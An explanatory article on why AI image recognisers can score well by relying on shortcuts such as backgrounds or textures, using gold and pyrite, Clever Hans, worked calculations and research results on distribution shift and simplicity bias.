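# Why AI systems can recognise things without understanding what distinguishes them

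## What is the difference between recognising a thing and knowing what sets it apart?

In a recognition task, an AI system assigns an input, such as a photograph, to a category or an identity. Phone apps that name a bird from a snapshot do this, and so does hospital software that marks a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia. The system bases its decision on features, which are any properties of the input it can use. These include the colour of a wing and the outline of a beak, but also the lawn behind the bird.

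Many AI systems now recognise things with high accuracy, but they can do so by relying on features that have little to do with what makes an object the kind of thing it is. A mineralogist who identifies a yellow stone as pyrite can usually also explain why pyrite looks like that, which other stones are mistaken for it, and what test result would change the identification. A program may give the same answer without any of this knowledge, and we can't tell from the answer alone whether it has it.

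### Training and scoring

Most recognisers are trained by supervised learning. Engineers collect examples, label each one correctly, and split the collection at random into a training set and a test set. The recogniser is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. For each training photograph, it outputs a probability for every category. A loss function combines the differences between those probabilities and the correct label into a single penalty, and an optimiser adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model gets pictures and labels but no information about what defines each category, so it can use any feature that lowers the penalty.

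The engineers then run the finished recogniser on the test set and report the share of correct answers. This catches a system that has merely memorised its training pictures, but little else, because the test pictures come from the same source. Formally, accuracy on a source P is the probability that the recogniser's answer f(x) matches the true label y for a photograph x drawn at random from P. A random test set from P estimates that probability well, but the estimate puts no limit on the accuracy for a different source Q. If every gold photograph in P has some giveaway and none in Q does, the same recogniser can be perfect on P and do no better than chance on Q.

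Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, fixed combinations of a task and a dataset. Most benchmarks take their test data from the same source as the training data. *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay by Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis in The Gradient, describes this as testing a weak form of generalisation.

A drop in accuracy between image sources can be hard to interpret, as a study of mineral photographs shows. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *RouteGraph-Mona*, trained a classifier on 955 photographs of seven minerals, including pyrite but not gold. It reached 93.94% on held-out photographs from the same set and 73.98% on a second set of the same seven minerals, a drop of twenty points that the first figure alone could not have shown. Most of the drop probably arises because the second set is harder, since a model trained on that set reached only 79.64% there. The change of source accounts for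 perhaps six points. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the second set is twice as large and Li and colleagues do not state which of their two underlying networks produced the cross-set figure. If it was the weaker one, the gap is about three points. A model trained on the second set and tested on the first reached 94.61%, with no loss, although the paper reports no check for photographs that the two sets share.

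### Gold and pyrite

Pyrite, a compound of iron and sulfur, is the mineral people most often mistake for gold. According to the United States Geological Survey's *Think you know which mineral Fool's Gold is?*, people confuse the two because of pyrite's lustre and yellowish hue. A photograph preserves both properties. The minerals also have visible differences. The Geology.com guide *Fool's Gold* describes pyrite as brassy and gold as golden yellow. It also describes pyrite as angular, often with cube faces and fine parallel lines, whereas most gold from streams has slightly rounded edges.

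A classifier can often identify a mineral from a photograph alone. In *Mineral Identification based on Deep Learning that Combines Image and Mohs Hardness*, Zeng, Xiao and colleagues (2020) trained one on photographs of 28 minerals from the online database Mindat, including 1,253 of gold and 1,239 of pyrite. Using only the photograph, it was correct 84.1% of the time. For comparison, *MineralImage5k* (Nesteruk, Agafonova and colleagues, 2023) puts the error rate of experienced mineralogists who work by eye at 10% to 20%.

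Suppose the training pictures come from a museum. The classifier could learn the brassy tint and the striations, which are the right features to learn. It could also learn that gold sits on white quartz, that the curator photographs precious pieces on black velvet, or that pyrite forms bright, perfect cubes. Steinmann and colleagues would sort these correlations by origin. They call correlations that exist in the world, such as the link between gold and quartz, world-induced. The velvet is sampling-induced because it comes from how somebody collected the pictures. Both kinds raise the classifier's score on held-out museum pictures.

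Outside the museum, both can fail. Most pyrite in nature has some tarnish, and it often occurs in quartz veins. Some crystalline gold is shaped much like pyrite, and gold with enough silver in it is whitish yellow. Zeng and colleagues blame quartz in the pictures for many of the errors their photograph-only model made.

A prospector who is unsure whether a stone is gold can test it, which a photograph does not allow. One test is density, which is about 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre for gold and about 5.0 for pyrite. The prospector weighs the stone in air (Wa) and under water (Wu), then computes Wa / (Wa − Wu) to get its density relative to water. A piece of pure gold that weighs 19.3 grams in air weighs 18.3 under water. A piece of pyrite with the same weight in air weighs about 15.4 under water, because it displaces nearly four times as much water. *Physical Characteristics of Minerals*,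 a City University of New York textbook, describes the streak test, in which a student scrapes the mineral across unglazed porcelain. Gold leaves a golden yellow line and pyrite a blackish one.

Density and streak are diagnostic features, which specialists use to tell a kind from its look-alikes and which work for a known reason. Gold's defining property, however, is its atomic number, 79. IUPAC's *chemical element*, an entry in the reference dictionary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, defines an element as a species of atoms with the same number of protons in the nucleus. Atoms with 79 protons are gold, whether they form a nugget, a vapour or a film too thin to weigh. Pyrite is a compound, so it is defined by its composition and crystal structure rather than by a single atomic number.

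### What the science adds

Scientific grounding is knowledge of the structure or mechanism that explains why an object has its features and when those features will be misleading. For gold, this knowledge provides four things that a list of reliable features lacks.

1. It explains why the features go together. The 79 protons pull so hard on gold's electrons that, by the figure in Silver (2026), in *Relatively Yellow*, some reach 58% of the speed of light. Relativity then alters the electron orbitals, the metal absorbs blue light, and what it reflects looks yellow. Silver metal, with a smaller nucleus, shows the effect far less and stays colourless. Heidelberg University's *Einstein’s Theory of Relativity Explains Fundamental Properties of Gold* traces gold's chemical behaviour to the same outer electrons. The heavy nucleus also contributes to the density. Pyrite's yellow has another origin,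 which USGS puts down to sulfur, so the resemblance between the two minerals is skin-deep and there is no reason to expect it to extend to weight.

2. It indicates when a feature will mislead. Someone who knows that colour depends on the electrons at the surface expects tarnish and silver content to change it. The same knowledge exposes the weak spot of the density test, which is excellent against pyrite and useless against tungsten, a metal almost exactly as dense as gold and for that reason a favourite filling for counterfeit bars.

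3. It shows which variations do not matter. Size, shape, lighting and background leave the nucleus alone. So does alloying, within limits. Natural gold always contains other metals and is therefore lighter than 19.3, but a specimen with a significant amount of gold, according to *Fool's Gold*, still has at least two to three times the density of pyrite. A person who had only memorised "19.3" would throw away a nugget that measured 16.

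4. It identifies the further test that would settle a doubtful case. Against pyrrhotite, another brassy iron sulfide, the test is a magnet. A flake that flashes in the pan may be mica, and a pin decides it, because mica breaks where gold bends. For a suspected tungsten bar, X-ray fluorescence of a drilled sample identifies the elements themselves.

The same four apply to birds, chest X-rays, orbits and drug molecules, and are the standard for judging the evidence on each. A system may well have some and lack others. Whether the missing ones matter if recognition is reliable enough is a separate question with its own philosophical literature.

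Engineers could give the classifier a diagnostic measurement along with the photograph. Zeng and colleagues added simulated values for hardness on the Mohs scale, which runs from 1 to 10, and accuracy rose from 84.1% to 94.0%. Nobody had measured the hardness of the roughly 35,000 photographed stones, so the researchers used each stone's species label to generate a random value around the middle of that species' known range. They did this in the test set as well as the training set, so the hardness values gave the classifier information about the correct label.

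The paper's table lists the hardness of corundum, the mineral of ruby and sapphire, as 2.0 to 2.5, about as soft as a fingernail. Its actual hardness is 9. The error had no apparent effect on accuracy, since malachite was the only mineral identified less accurately when hardness was added. A wrong value works as well as a right one if it only has to stand for the mineral's name.

In the 2021 journal version of *Mineral Identification*, a phone app based on the method correctly identified 71.2% of 73 real specimens from photographs alone and 89% when also given a hardness value. The researchers were not allowed to touch the specimens, so they again picked each hardness value from the range for the specimen's species, which they already knew. Real measurements might help just as much, but these experiments did not test that.

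### Clever Hans and the definition of a shortcut

The most famous case of an answer being given away along with the question is that of Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting in Berlin in 1904. Hans appeared to read, count, do sums and name musical notes, and he answered by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst set out to learn how Hans did this. In *Clever Hans*, he describes the decisive step as asking questions to which nobody present knew the answer.

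Pfungst showed the horse cards with numbers on them. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody could see the card, he was right in 8% of 49. When von Osten asked about an 8 he hadn't seen, Hans tapped fourteen times. After von Osten looked at the card, Hans tapped eight times. In the addition test, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so only Hans could have known the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total.

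Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. When people asked him a question, they bent forward very slightly, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and he stopped. They did this without meaning to, and bystanders who did not know what to look for never noticed it. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had given unclear results because the horse kept straining to see past the edge, and some observers had concluded from such trials that he needed no visual signs.

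Hans had a remarkable skill, but it wasn't arithmetic. No number of ordinary performances would have revealed this, because the questioner always knew the answer.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks come from shortcuts, which they define as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to more challenging conditions. Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons appear elsewhere, its accuracy falls to chance, because it learned their positions instead of their shapes.

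The definition depends on whether a rule works on three kinds of data: the training set, a standard test set from the same source ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed), and data that differ systematically from both ("o.o.d.", for out of distribution). Geirhos and colleagues sort features by how many of these a rule based on them works on. The mineral column applies their scheme to the museum.

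| Kind of feature | Stars and moons | Gold and pyrite | Works on training set | Works on standard test set | Works under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Some pixel is white | The stone is shiny | No | No | No |
| Overfitting | Quirks of single training pictures | A scratch on one specimen | Yes | No | No |
| Shortcut | Position in the picture | Black velvet behind the stone | Yes | Yes | No |
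| Intended | Shape | Density, if someone measures it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A stable feature is one that clears all three hurdles for every condition of interest. Those conditions vary from person to person, so density is stable for a prospector worried about pyrite but not for a bullion dealer worried about tungsten. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended depends on the observer, and Steinmann and colleagues similarly say that relevance depends on the task. For example, quartz is relevant to someone deciding where to dig.

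Position and shape fit the training pictures equally well, so the data gave the network no reason to prefer shape. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network would not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use. Geirhos and colleagues advise crediting a system with a high-level ability only when a shortcut cannot adequately explain its performance, though they add that networks may well acquire such abilities. A benchmark score alone is weak evidence for or against such an ability.

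### Distribution shift and feature discovery

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets later. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a classifier moves from studio lighting to torchlight. In label shift, each category looks the same as before but the proportions change. If a recogniser that is right on 95% of gold and 95% of pyrite is given 100 grains of gold and 9,900 of pyrite, it will label 95 grains of gold and 495 of pyrite as gold, so about five out of six of its "gold" labels will be wrong. In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. Some pyrite has gold in its structure, so a stone that a museum labels pyrite may be gold ore to a mining company.

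Shortcuts fail when the link between a feature and the category changes. Suppose a museum has equal numbers of gold and pyrite photographs, and quartz appears in 90% of the gold ones and 20% of the pyrite ones (the figures are invented). A rule that labels every photograph with quartz as gold and the rest as pyrite is right 85% of the time. In a district where gold lies loose in streams and pyrite sits in veins, quartz might appear with 10% of the gold and 70% of the pyrite. On equal numbers of photographs from there, the same rule is right 20% of the time. The minerals have not changed, and a person could still tell them apart by measuring their density with a scale and a cup of water.

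In feature discovery, researchers use the same kind of learning to find features that separate categories and that nobody specified in advance. Networks do find such features. Geirhos and colleagues mention that classifiers rely on high-frequency patterns in images, almost invisible to the human eye, and they count these patterns as shortcuts. If a mineral classifier separated gold from pyrite by a fine surface texture that no mineralogist had described, its accuracy would not show whether the texture came from the crystals or from the museum's camera. To find out, researchers would need new specimens, a different camera and, ideally, an explanation of the texture based on the mineral's structure.

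## Why does training favour features that merely predict?

A recogniser learns only from inputs and their labels, so training weights each feature by how well it predicts those labels, regardless of why it predicts them.

The simplest recogniser multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Let y be the correct label and m the total multiplied by y, so that m is positive when the recogniser is right and large when it is right by a wide margin. A standard loss function is log(1 + e^−m) for each example. To reduce the average loss, the optimiser changes the weight of a feature x in proportion to the average of yx / (1 + e^m) over the training examples. The factor 1 / (1 + e^m) is close to 1 for bad mistakes and close to 0 for examples that the recogniser already gets right by a wide margin. A feature therefore gains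 weight if its sign tends to match the label on examples that the recogniser still gets wrong. If black velvet appears behind every gold specimen, it can gain weight in this way just as density can.

### A calculation with two features

Suppose a museum has equal numbers of gold specimens (y = +1) and pyrite specimens (y = −1), with two measurements of each. The stable feature, x1, is a rough density reading, rescaled so that its mean is y and its standard deviation is 1. The shortcut, x2, is the darkness of the backdrop, with mean y and standard deviation 0.5. Both follow normal distributions, and for a given mineral they are independent. (The figures are invented.)

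For a normal feature with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the odds that a reading x came from gold rather than pyrite is ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²) / 2σ², which simplifies to 2x/σ². This is 2x1 for density and 8x2 for the backdrop. Because the features are independent, their log odds add up, so the best possible rule answers "gold" whenever 2x1 + 8x2 is positive, weighting the backdrop four times as heavily as the density. Given enough specimens, training with the loss above produces the same weights.

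The rule's accuracy depends on the total T = x1 + 4x2. On museum specimens, T has mean y + 4y = 5y and variance 1² + 4² × 0.5² = 5, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The rule is wrong only when noise gives T the wrong sign. Zero is 5/√5 = 2.24 standard deviations from the mean and T is normally distributed, so the rule is correct 98.7% of the time.

If another museum chooses its backdrops at random, x2 has mean 0 and the same spread. The mean of T shrinks to y, which is 0.45 standard deviations from zero, and accuracy falls to 67.3%. If a third museum puts pyrite rather than gold on velvet, x2 has mean −y and T has mean y − 4y = −3y. That is 1.34 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the rule is right 9.0% of the time. For a rule that uses density alone, the mean is one standard deviation from zero in all three museums, so its accuracy is 84.1% in each.

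| Rule | Backdrop as in training | Backdrop random | Backdrop reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training: x1 + 4x2 | 98.7% | 67.3% | 9.0% |
| Backdrop only: x2 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Equal weights: x1 + x2 | 96.3% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| Density only: x1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Engineers who choose by score on held-out specimens from the first museum will choose the 1-to-4 rule and rank the density rule last. More specimens from that museum would only bring the weights closer to 1 to 4. Equal weights would score 2.4 points lower there and 41 points higher where the backdrop is reversed, but the engineers cannot see that gain. Their choice is also sensible if conditions seldom change. The density rule scores higher overall only if the backdrop is reversed for more than about 16% of future specimens.

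In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) found a real case in which the benchmark favoured the fragile rule. They trained a model to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values can't affect which one wins. A model with all 59 features explained 85% of the variation on ordinary test problems but only 23% on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change explained 45% on both. When they computed the features from ranks instead of values, the model explained 66% even after stretching. However, this method came last on ordinary problems.

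*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of conflict a structural failure, meaning that a recogniser cannot reach the best score on the training source without using the shortcut. The paper cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring them would have lowered the score.

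### Simple features come first

The museum calculation treats both features as equally easy to extract, which is seldom true of features in a photograph. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it, and shows that a network can favour a more available feature over one that predicts better. The paper derives this bias for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. The bias does not arise in a linear network like the one above.

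Standard training tends to find simple rules, a tendency known as simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. They then stacked pictures in pairs, with a handwritten 0 and a car in one class and a handwritten 1 and a truck in the other. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Shuffling the vehicles among the pictures did not change their accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced them to guessing. One of the same networks could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the vehicles to use.

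In that dataset the digits were also the better predictor. Shah and colleagues therefore built a second dataset from artificial data, in which the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each of several complex features allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Without the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples scored 100%. A network that used the complex features would have scored higher on a benchmark, but training never produced one while the simple feature was present.

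These are extreme cases built to expose the bias, and gradient descent may not be its only cause. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes evidence that other optimisers also favour simple solutions, possibly because such solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights. The bias can also be avoided. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that gets networks to use the vehicles in the digit-and-vehicle pictures.

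Simplicity can also protect a recogniser. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule takes L bits to write down, plus D extra bits per example because its predictions are imperfect, so the total for N examples is L + N × D bits. A complex stable rule gives a shorter total description than a simple shortcut once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If the stable rule takes 2,000 more bits to write down and saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives the shorter description beyond 20,000 examples.

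They tested this on handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a watermark. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. With more data, networks switched from using colour to using the shape of the digit. In experiments where the watermarks predicted better than shape but required memorising many patterns, networks given still more data switched from shape to the watermarks. In the museum, the switch to density alone never happens, because density and the backdrop together always predict better than density alone.

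### What the XOR proof shows

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that training can favour an imperfect shortcut over a rule that is always right. Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

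The network has two layers with ReLU units and starts from small random weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers, using a fresh random batch of examples at each step. The third number correlates with the label, while neither of the first two does on its own, so the early updates mostly strengthen the shortcut. The XOR feature also grows, but it is much weaker at this stage. Soon the network uses the third number to classify nearly every example, and does so by a wide margin. The factor 1 / (1 + e^m) is then close to zero for all but the counterexamples, which removes most of the gradient that would have strengthened the XOR feature.

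As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on counterexamples. By then the network has seen at least about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, which makes counterexamples vanishingly rare. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a fixed and large enough share of counterexamples, several units learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups correctly but also kept the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) offers an explanation for such recoveries. Once a shortcut has fitted the examples that agree with it, they contribute little to each update, so the counterexamples account for a larger share of it. In capable models this can be enough to overcome the bias. Whether the fading signal stops the network from learning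 the right rule or lets it do so seems to depend largely on how many counterexamples there are.

Batch size may matter too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models each training example as a player that can strengthen either a part of the network that reads the shortcut or a part that reads the stable feature. Each player's payoff is the drop in its own loss. In this model, the players end up favouring the shortcut when the network trains on all the data at once, and the stable feature when it trains on small random batches. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, the network learned colour first and digit shape later, and smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour.

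This looks inconsistent with the XOR proof, in which random batches do not stop the network from relying on the shortcut. Different assumptions probably explain the difference. Li, Gai and Zhang assume that part of the network can already detect the stable feature, while in the XOR proof the shortcut stops that part from developing. The XOR proof also requires batches so large that their randomness hardly matters.

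### Many rules fit equally well

Sometimes the training data do not favour the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different recognisers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 per day with a D of 2 days. The two forecasts match the early case counts equally well, but in the standard epidemic model the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% in the first and about 5% in the second.

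The same thing happens with image recognisers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The copies averaged 75.9% on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and these scores were only weakly related to the copies' scores on the usual test.

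Reliance on a particular shortcut can vary in the same way. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, differing only in their random seeds, to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them did about equally well on the benchmark. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated each profession with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

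A structural failure should appear in every copy, since all of them learn from the same misleading data. Underspecification makes the copies differ, and it is easier to remedy, because a recogniser that uses the stable feature may score as well as the others. In the museum, a recogniser that gives up the backdrop scores 14.6 points lower. The digit-and-vehicle pictures fall between these two cases. A network could have used both halves and still scored 100%, yet every network used the digits alone. This is an example of inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to adopt a certain kind of rule when the data allow several.

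Differences between seeds also make benchmark comparisons less reliable. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons between medical imaging models whose scores varied by about one point from seed to seed. A one-point lead was weak evidence that a method was better, however large the test set, because more test images don't reduce the variation between training runs. They estimated that variation from small datasets, so the problem may be milder in large ones.

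### Classifiers that model the whole input

The recognisers discussed so far are discriminative, which means they learn the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), and can ignore any part of the input that does not improve that estimate. A generative classifier learns the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y). To classify an input, it multiplies the input's probability under each label by how common that label is, then picks the label with the highest result.

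Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from modern generative models. For images they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They added random noise to a photograph several times, had the model remove it each time given each label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text they used a language model that starts from a marker for the class, and chose the class that made the text most probable.

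On five benchmarks, they compared these with ordinary training and with three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. The scores under changed conditions come from new hospitals or later years, from the group of examples with the lowest accuracy (such as water birds on land), or from both.

| Benchmark and task | What changes | Ordinary training | Best of the three other methods | Generative | Same-source accuracy, ordinary → generative |
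|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: water or land bird | Background | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% → 96.8% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% → 91.2% |
| Camelyon17: tumour in tissue slides | Hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% → 98.3% |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Region and year | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% → 62.8% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Group mentioned | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% → 79.8% |

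The generative classifiers did best on all five datasets when conditions changed. Their lead was very large on Waterbirds and negligible on CelebA, and on CivilComments they lost almost 11 points on ordinary test data. All the models were trained from scratch, so the results do not show how generative classifiers compare with recognisers already trained on broad collections of images or text.

Li, Kumar and Pathak explain the generative model's advantage with the same fading signal that appears in the XOR proof. Once a discriminative network has fitted most examples with a shortcut, it learns little more from them. A generative model has to account for the bird's feathers and beak as well as the water behind it, and it can always improve its account of an example. Measurements on CivilComments support this explanation. In the discriminative model, the updates from examples that fit the shortcut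 soon shrank almost to nothing. In the generative model, they did not shrink and were about as large as those from the counterexamples.

Training a discriminative model to predict the text as well as the label left its accuracy on the worst group at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for a generative model of the same size. Modelling text is therefore not enough, and the model benefits from learning how the text depends on the class. Larger discriminative image networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size does not explain the difference there.

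Modelling the whole input still does not guarantee that the classifier will rely on the right part of it. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, gives each independent feature a weight equal to the difference between its class means divided by its variance. In the museum example, the weights are 2/1 = 2 for density and 2/0.25 = 8 for the backdrop, again a ratio of 1 to 4. The generative classifier would therefore score the same 9.0% when the backdrop reverses.

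The generative method does better when the stable feature is more consistent than the shortcut. In an artificial test by Li, Kumar and Pathak, the stable feature had a standard deviation of 0.15 and the shortcut indicated the correct class 90% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, the generative method, gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while an ordinary discriminative method needed thousands. When they raised the stable feature's standard deviation to 0.6, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one under both the original and the changed conditions. The researchers also say that classifying with diffusion models currently takes too much computation to be practical.

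No method of fitting the first museum's data can show that density is the reliable feature. That requires outside information, such as data from a second museum with different backdrops. Invariance and group-robust training use this kind of evidence.

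## Do image recognisers keep working when conditions change, and does scale fix it?

Much of what researchers know about the features real networks use comes from networks trained on everyday photographs, above all those in ImageNet. In the 2010s, researchers had two accounts of how these networks worked. In the first, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the network recognises a car by the shape those parts form. In the second, small patches of fur, feathers or metal are enough for the network to recognise an object.

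### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the two accounts on pictures in which shape and texture disagree. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, scan a picture with the same small pattern detectors at every position.) The researchers made 1,280 such pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and four networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, and the researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, the standard network in this line of research, chose the texture 77.9% of the time, and the older AlexNet 57.1%.

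The training photographs explain much of this. A BagNet is a network that processes a picture as a bag of small squares, without information about how they fit together. With squares of only 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The same kind of BagNet, trained and tested on the repainted pictures, scored 10.0%, while a ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. That ResNet-50 also chose the shape in 81% of the conflict pictures, up from 22%. The design had always been able to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet did little to encourage this. The retrained network also coped better with nearly every distortion the researchers tried, except blur.

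Later researchers found faults in the conflict test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed textures still carried colour and bits of outline, and that style transfer spread them over the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the score is a ratio, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right gets the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. They also asked people to identify the textures in the conflict pictures, and agreement was poor, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

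Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the squares to destroy shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, or took out the colour. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each model kept.

| | Coarse shuffle (3 × 3) | Fine shuffle (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
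| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The paper concludes that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as an ear or the rim of a wheel, and have no built-in bias towards texture. But the columns are not quite comparable, because by the paper's measurements smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show how much training matters. The same ResNet-50 design kept 28% of its accuracy under fine shuffling after basic training and 62% after a modern recipe. CLIP, a model that learns by matching pictures to captions, kept about as much as people did. Some of ResNet-50's gain may come from practice, because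 modern recipes include image edits that resemble the shuffling.

Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 pictures that show one cue at a time, and on it ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is no preference. Half of the categories have a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, and the other half have a distinctive texture, such as a strawberry. Both results could be right, because this set measures how well a network can use each cue by itself, while the conflict pictures measured which cue it follows when the two disagree.

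In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) held local detail fixed by generating sets of 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures use the same pieces, so a model can tell them apart only by the arrangement. A model scores a point if it names both pictures correctly, and chance is under 2%. Two vision transformers, networks that can relate any part of a picture to any other, had the same basic design and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The first, trained on category labels, scored 76.35% on ImageNet and 23.61% on the anagrams. The second, SigLIP, trained on pictures paired with text, scored 74.96% on ImageNet and 77.78% on the anagrams.

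Training on repainted pictures hardly changed the anagram score. It seems to have made networks use texture less without making them much better at recognising how parts fit together. So the 2018 finding holds in a narrower form. Early ImageNet networks relied on local detail, both texture and small parts, and made little use of overall arrangement. Better training can change that, but ImageNet accuracy doesn't show whether it has.

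Whether texture counts as a shortcut is also debatable. Skin texture is a real feature of elephants, and a zoologist might use it to identify one. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images depend more on texture than networks for everyday objects do, which is reasonable when the categories include fields and housing estates. Texture becomes a shortcut when the network also needs to recognise elephants in fog, in drawings or in bronze.

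### The cow on the beach

A widely cited example of how backgrounds affect recognition involves cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs through Clarifai, a commercial tagging service. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. In one photograph of cows on a beach, none of its top five labels named an animal, and in another the closest was "mammal".

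The three cow photographs don't prove that networks recognise cows by the grass, though people often cite them as proof. The photographs differ in much more than the grass, and Beery and colleagues offered them only as an illustration. They measured error rates on images from wildlife cameras, which rose from 19% at familiar sites to 41% at new ones. The Waterbirds results are better evidence about backgrounds in particular, because that benchmark uses deliberately chosen backgrounds for its birds.

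### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that they come from features in the data, whereas many researchers had treated them as flaws in the networks.

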